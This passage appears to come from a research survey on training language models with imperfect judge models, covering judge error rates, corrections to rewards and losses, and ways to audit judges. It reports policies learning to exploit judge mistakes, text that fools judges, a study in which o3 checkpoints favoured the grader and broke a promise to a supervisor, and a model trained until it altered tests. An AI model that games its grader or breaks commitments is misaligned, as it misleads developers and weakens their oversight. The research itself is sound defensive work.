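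To measure judge error, the team gave the panel the same rubrics as the training judge. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that had newly earned credit since the previous check and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
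| Weak judge, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong judge, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, about a tenth of the weak judge's verdicts on medical criteria were false positives, but by the end about two thirds of the policy's new credits were wrong. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored higher with the panel, but the share of wrong credits under the weak judge grew by about the same amount.

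The kinds of mistake the judge made hardly changed during training. It gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred things the answer had not stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as often. This policy seems to have learned to trigger the judge's ordinary mistakes more often, whereas Liu and colleagues' policies learned something new late in training.

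HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, provided an outside measure of how much training with each judge could improve the policy. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge, it peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Stopping the weak-judge run at step 200 would have given about three quarters of the strong judge's gain. But the developer could not have told from the training reward when to stop, since it was at or near its highest in the final checks.

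Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal in the policy itself. They gave it the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

Rubric error remained even with the strong judge. When the panel used the medical rubrics, it preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics it usually preferred the original model's. On a seven-point scale, it rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The answers had become nearly three times as long.

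The rubrics are a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could go wrong. A more accurate judge roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine but did not eliminate it. Whether the policy became worse overall depends partly on the measure, because its HealthBench score had improved. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what an answer includes, though less than these rubrics do.

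The panel's own verdicts are uncertain too. On criteria that medical and science experts had graded, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with the experts. The strong training judge scored just over 80, about the same as the panel. Some of the "wrong" credits under the strong judge may therefore be ordinary disagreements between equally good graders. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only about four to six points lower, yet the policies trained with it went wrong much more. The team trained each combination only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

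### Policies that side with the grader

A policy that has learned one judge's biases may lose its advantage when the judge changes. A more general strategy would be to work out what each grader rewards and produce that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for this tendency in four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

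A model that follows its grader and one that follows its developer behave identically when the grader and developer want the same thing, so the team created a conflict. For each version of o3, they trained one copy on invented documents in which graders preferred one coding style and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each side wanted but not how a model should respond. The team then compared how often the two copies used a given style. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. In conflicts between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

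The team also tested whether the model would break a promise to finish a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded task completion and leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time after reading the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

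Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks until it learned to alter the tests. On one style choice, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. The shift increased much less in a cheating version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, from 2 points to 15.

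The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, where the grader in the documents was an automatic code grader. It does not show that a policy trained with a judge model would develop the same tendency. If one did, a gold judge would be less useful for detecting the problem, because Højmark and colleagues expect a model that pursues its grader's approval to score well on evaluations too.

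## Repairs: tests of ways to get better labels from an imperfect judge

A developer who cannot find a better judge can still try to get better labels from the one they have by adjusting the rewards for the judge's known error rates, adding some human labels, rechecking the least reliable verdicts, or discarding doubtful ones. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every one of these repairs against only one kind of error. A repair that works on random mistakes may do nothing about mistakes that the policy has learned to exploit.

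### Correcting rewards for known error rates

Suppose the developer knows the judge's false positive rate $f_+$ and false negative rate $f_-$. An incorrect answer earns an average reward of $f_+$, and a correct one earns $1-f_-$, which equals $f_+ + J$. Subtracting $f_+$ from every reward $r$ and dividing by J gives a corrected reward

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f_+}{J}$$

which averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, just like a perfect judge's rewards. With the example judge from MATH-500, which has a J of 0.502, an accepted answer gets +1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67.

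The rewards are right on average, but individual rewards become noisier as J shrinks. Their variance is $f_-(1-f_-)/J^2$ for correct answers and $f_+(1-f_+)/J^2$ for incorrect ones. If both error rates are 25%, J is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.9, nearly as large as the difference in average reward between correct and incorrect answers. If both are 45%, J is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 5.

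Standard GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the group's mean removes $f_+$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes $J$. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. It gets this estimate by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that comes from the judge's errors. For Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the paper uses the corrected rewards directly.

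They tested the Dr. GRPO version on GSM8K and on programming problems, with reward models as judges.

| Policy and task | Judge's J | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 0.46 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 0.46 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
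| Qwen3-0.6B, programming | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, programming | 0.24 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

It is not clear that better labels produced these gains. The team used one pair of error rates for all questions, so in Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, $1/J$. This adds no information about which answers are right. It has the same effect as taking larger steps with a weaker KL penalty, which a developer could do without knowing the error rates. In a test with artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected rewards but 65.7% with perfect ones, so something other than correcting the labels must have helped. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization.

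The correction for standard GRPO does change the balance between questions, because it restores some of the weight that false positives take away from hard ones. With one judge, it raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1%. But the team also tried correcting the rewards and then dividing them by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards. The division should cancel the correction and leave training unchanged, yet that run scored 72.8%. Since two runs that should be equivalent differed by almost four points, the 2.6-point gain may be due to chance.

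Cai and colleagues tested this kind of correction and another that needs only the false negative rate, $f_-$. The second kind can give accepted answers a weight of $f_-$ and rejected answers a weight of $-(1-f_-)$. Correct answers then get an average weight of zero and incorrect ones get −J, whatever the false positive rate. This moves the policy away from wrong answers without dividing by a small J. To estimate $f_-$ during training, the team sent about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small model. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

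The second correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even when it used the true share of wrong keys. A wrong key rejects every correct answer to its question, and an average error rate doesn't identify which questions have wrong keys. Neither correction has a published test against exploitable false positives, but the Suez example suggests that the policy would still learn to give the wrong date, 1859. The judge that always accepts 1859 has the same overall error rates as the example judge, so 1859 would get a corrected reward of 1.32 every time, while the true date would get 1 on average.

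Sampling more answers to each question doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute for better labels. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) describes training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with artificial false positives and false negatives. The resulting gap in accuracy remained even when the researchers substantially increased the number of answers per question.

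### Correcting a dataset with some human labels

Error rates reduce a judge to two numbers. A sample of human labels can also show what kinds of answer the judge gets wrong. Xia and colleagues use such a sample to correct the DPO loss. They have the judge label all the pairs, including the $n$ pairs that people have labelled, and compute

$$L = L_{\text{judge}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\text{judge's label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big]$$

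Here $L_{\text{judge}}$ is the ordinary DPO loss on the large set of judge-labelled pairs, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on one human-labelled pair. The bracket is zero wherever the judge and the human agree, so the sum measures how much the judge's mistakes distort the loss. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for human-labelled pairs that come from a different source than the judge-labelled ones. It is larger for pairs that resemble the judge-labelled ones, and it is 1 if both sets have the same source.

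In the earlier Suez example, the judge preferred 1859 to 1869 in 80% of comparisons, while people always chose 1869. Let $u$ be the margin by which the policy favours 1869. The judge's labels alone give a loss of

$$-0.2\log\sigma(u) - 0.8\log\sigma(-u)$$

which is lowest when the policy favours the wrong date. Each disagreement in the human sample contributes $\log\sigma(u)-\log\sigma(-u)$, which equals $u$. Subtracting $0.8u$ leaves $-\log\sigma(u)$, exactly the loss if every label were correct. When the developer simply mixed the two kinds of label, people had to supply more than 37.5% of them before the policy would favour the true date. With the correction, the developer needs only enough human labels to measure the 80% accurately.

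Xia and colleagues tested the method on three tasks and built a different bias into the judge for each. By default, 20% of the labels were trusted. The table gives win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against existing texts for the other two tasks.

| Task | Bias built into the judge | Trusted and judge labels mixed | Debiased DPO | Trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
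| Positive film reviews | Prefers the first answer when scores are close | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Prefers longer answers | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Prefers text that the judge finds likely | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The judges agreed with the trusted labels on 63% to 67% of pairs. The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to training on trusted labels alone. For summaries, debiased DPO with 10% trusted labels did about as well as ordinary mixing with 30% trusted labels. The weights $w_i$ added only about half a point.

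The trusted labels came from models rather than from people hired for the experiment. A reward model labelled the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the other two tasks and also graded the results. GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the training, measured smaller gains of 2.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for dialogue, though the dialogue gain is within the margin of error. The team also developed a method for online training, in which the policy writes new answers as it learns. On summaries, this method gained 4.3 points when graded by Claude Haiku but lost 0.6 when graded by GPT-6 Luna.

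These results are encouraging for reducing systematic error, which extra judge labels cannot fix. But each judge had a simple, constant bias, and the policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a limit on this kind of correction in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. They considered a developer measuring a model's accuracy with a few human labels and unlimited judge verdicts. The developer can average the judge's verdicts, then add the average of human label minus verdict on the human-labelled answers. This estimate is unbiased however biased the judge is.

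Its precision depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. At best, the verdicts make each human label worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2} \qquad\text{labels, where}\qquad \rho^2 = \frac{J^2\,p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}$$

Here $p$ is the model's accuracy and $a$ is the share of answers the judge accepts. The theorem covers judges whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. For these judges, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the verdicts can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

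The saving in human labels can be much smaller. If a policy answers 70% of questions correctly, the example judge makes 1,000 human labels worth about as much as 1,330 without the judge, even though its verdicts are right 79% of the time. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that judges could more than double the value of human labels only when strong judges assessed a much weaker model. Larger gains are possible when judging is far easier than answering, because the judge can then be much more accurate than the model.

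This theorem about evaluation applies only partly to training. Xia and colleagues' corrected loss has the same form as the estimate of accuracy, so a weak judge also limits how precisely a developer can estimate a given policy's loss. But training can succeed without a precise estimate. If a judge errs at random and its J is positive, its labels push the policy in the right direction on average, even if the policy is already more accurate than the judge. The theorem therefore does not limit how much a policy can learn from a weaker judge, though it does apply when the developer checks the trained policy's accuracy. A judge's bias can also vary with the model it is judging, so a correction measured on the starting policy may no longer fit after training.

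### Checking again where the judge is unreliable

A second check takes less compute if the developer uses it only on verdicts that are often wrong. Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers but reject many correct ones, such as 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3. In an audit of about 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. *TinyV* (2025) introduced a small model that reconsiders only the answers a rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi put the gain from TinyV at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6% more time per training step. Another checker that combined rules with a model, in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, gained 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.

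A second model that rechecks rejected answers can accept wrong ones, and TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. On MATH-500, the rule-based checker had no false positives and a false negative rate of 10.4%. Suppose a second model accepts 80% of the correct answers that the checker rejects and 5% of the wrong ones. J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, rises from 0.90 to 0.93, but on a question the policy answers correctly 20% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 100% to 83%. Rechecking rejections is safer on questions the policy usually answers correctly, because there are few wrong answers to accept by mistake.

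Language-model judges more often err by accepting wrong answers, so rechecking their acceptances makes more sense. Another option is to train the judge to resist known tricks. Gupta and Joshi tested this repair after policies had collapsed by exploiting a yes-or-no judge. They searched for short pieces of text that made the judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned it to reject them. Averaged over ten runs, false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A new search still found text that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a policy that explored further might have found it too.

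### A little outside verification

A policy that labels its own answers by majority vote tends to collapse because no outside check corrects popular mistakes. JURY-RL, a system that Gupta and Joshi cite, adds a proof gate, which takes the policy's most common answer and tries to prove in Lean that it is correct. On one model, the average score over nine benchmarks was 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training on correct labels, and results were similar on two other models. The gate can still make mistakes when it translates a question into formal language, and its precision was 84.5%. It also works only for questions that the system can state formally, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot.

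A developer can buy labels for a small share of the other questions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), also in Gupta and Joshi's survey, tested this with labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they picked the problems at random.

The choice of which questions to label affects how many wrong labels remain. In another study, the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions. Labelling a random fifth of the questions would correct about a fifth of those mistakes, leaving 21% of all questions with a wrong label. If the developer could label the same number of questions but pick only ones where the majority is wrong, 6% would remain. Real selection methods will fall somewhere in between, because the developer doesn't know in advance where the mistakes are.

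The same approach works for faulty tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of programming problems that used 16 sampled answers per problem to predict which tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the expected false positives.

Exploitable errors need much more outside checking. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. With a perfect check every ten steps, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a collapse took one every two steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the feature that triggered the error, because the faulty checker still rewarded it between perfect checks.

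### Discarding, asking twice and pooling

Discarding doubtful labels needs no outside source, but it can remove a lot of data. Gao and colleagues' confidence filter removed more than half of their pairs. Keeping only the items on which all nine of Kohli's judges agreed would have removed 68% of the data, and 9.1% of the remaining labels would still have been wrong. Filtering also removes a disproportionate share of hard questions, because judges disagree most on them, and these are often the questions from which the policy could learn most.

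Giving doubtful labels less weight can work better than removing them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tested both options with a checker whose accepted answers were correct only 25% to 39% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that weighting the votes by its verdicts beat a plain majority vote in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Filtering answers by the same verdicts made results worse.

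A common filter for pairwise judging is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and keep only the pairs where it picks the same answer both times. Suppose the judge picks the better answer 80% of the time and its two choices are independent. The choices match on 68% of pairs, and 94% of the matching choices are right. Under the earlier rule, random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ multiply the value of a pair by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, so 100 pairs judged once are worth 36 clean pairs, and the same 100 judged in both orders are worth 53.

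But the second option takes 200 calls to the judge. Spending those calls on 200 different pairs, each judged once in a random order, would be worth 72 clean pairs. Asking twice therefore makes sense when pairs are scarce, but not when the developer can easily generate more. However, if the judge picks whichever answer comes first on more than half of the pairs and is right on the rest, asking in both orders is worth more than labelling twice as many pairs. Neither approach removes a bias that doesn't depend on the order of the answers, such as a preference for longer answers or for the date 1859.

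Pooling several judges has the same weakness, because judges share many of their mistakes. One method that Gupta and Joshi cite tries to estimate the judges' shared errors and correct for them. It beat a majority vote on most benchmarks and stopped two pieces of text that had fooled the judges. In Kohli's experiments, however, better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one with independent errors. Neither study tested its methods in reinforcement learning, where a policy would have time to find mistakes the whole panel makes.

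### Measuring a judge before using it

Every repair here works better if the developer knows what mistakes the judge makes on the policy's own answers. The audits found that published error rates are a poor substitute for this knowledge.

The developer can start by sorting questions into a few difficulty bands and sampling the policy's answers in each band. People who can recognise a correct answer then label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. Sampling one answer per question is best. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, 400 answers to 50 questions would provide about as much information as 85 answers to different questions.

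Suppose the developer labels 400 answers to hard questions, and the policy got 80 of them right.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct answers | 67 | 13 |
| 320 incorrect answers | 108 | 212 |

The false negative rate is 13 out of 80, or 16%, and the false positive rate is 108 out of 320, or 34%. The usual 95% interval for a rate $f$ measured on $m$ answers is

$$f \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{m}}$$

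which gives 8% to 24% for false negatives and 29% to 39% for false positives. The first interval is wider because the policy produced so few correct answers. J is 0.50, and combining the two uncertainties gives an interval from 0.40 to 0.60. Halving the width would take four times as many labels.

El Mansouri and colleagues give a more conservative formula, which guarantees the stated accuracy instead of approximating it. Under this formula, estimating J to within 20% of its value with 95% confidence requires about 880 correct and 880 incorrect answers when J is 0.5. The number grows in proportion to $1/J^2$, so a worse judge, with a J of 0.25, needs four times as many.

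The developer can use the earlier formulas to estimate the quality of the preference pairs from the same counts. These error rates nearly match the example judge's, so the result is the same as for its hard question. Only 36% of pairs would rank a correct answer above a wrong one, and 58% would rank one wrong answer above another. The developer might decide that these questions need reference answers or a stricter judge, even if the judge does well on the easier bands.

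A developer cannot find a rare exploitable error from error rates alone. If none of the 320 incorrect answers contains a particular trick, the trick could still appear in almost 1% of the policy's wrong answers. The developer should read the 108 false positives for common features and test the judge on answers that no competent judge would accept. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols or stock openings, with no solution after them, as correct 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time.

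The developer then has to repeat the measurement during training, starting early, because some policies learn to exploit a judge within 50 to 200 steps. Between measurements, the share of answers that the judge accepts can reveal a change in its error rates without extra labelling. If the error rates stay fixed, this share cannot exceed $1-f_-$, even for a policy that is always right. For the judge in the table, the ceiling is 84%, or 92% at the top of its interval. If the judge starts accepting 95% of answers to these questions, its error rates must have changed. The policy may have learned to write correct answers in a form the judge recognises, or to get wrong answers accepted. Labelling a few dozen of the newly accepted answers by hand will usually show which.
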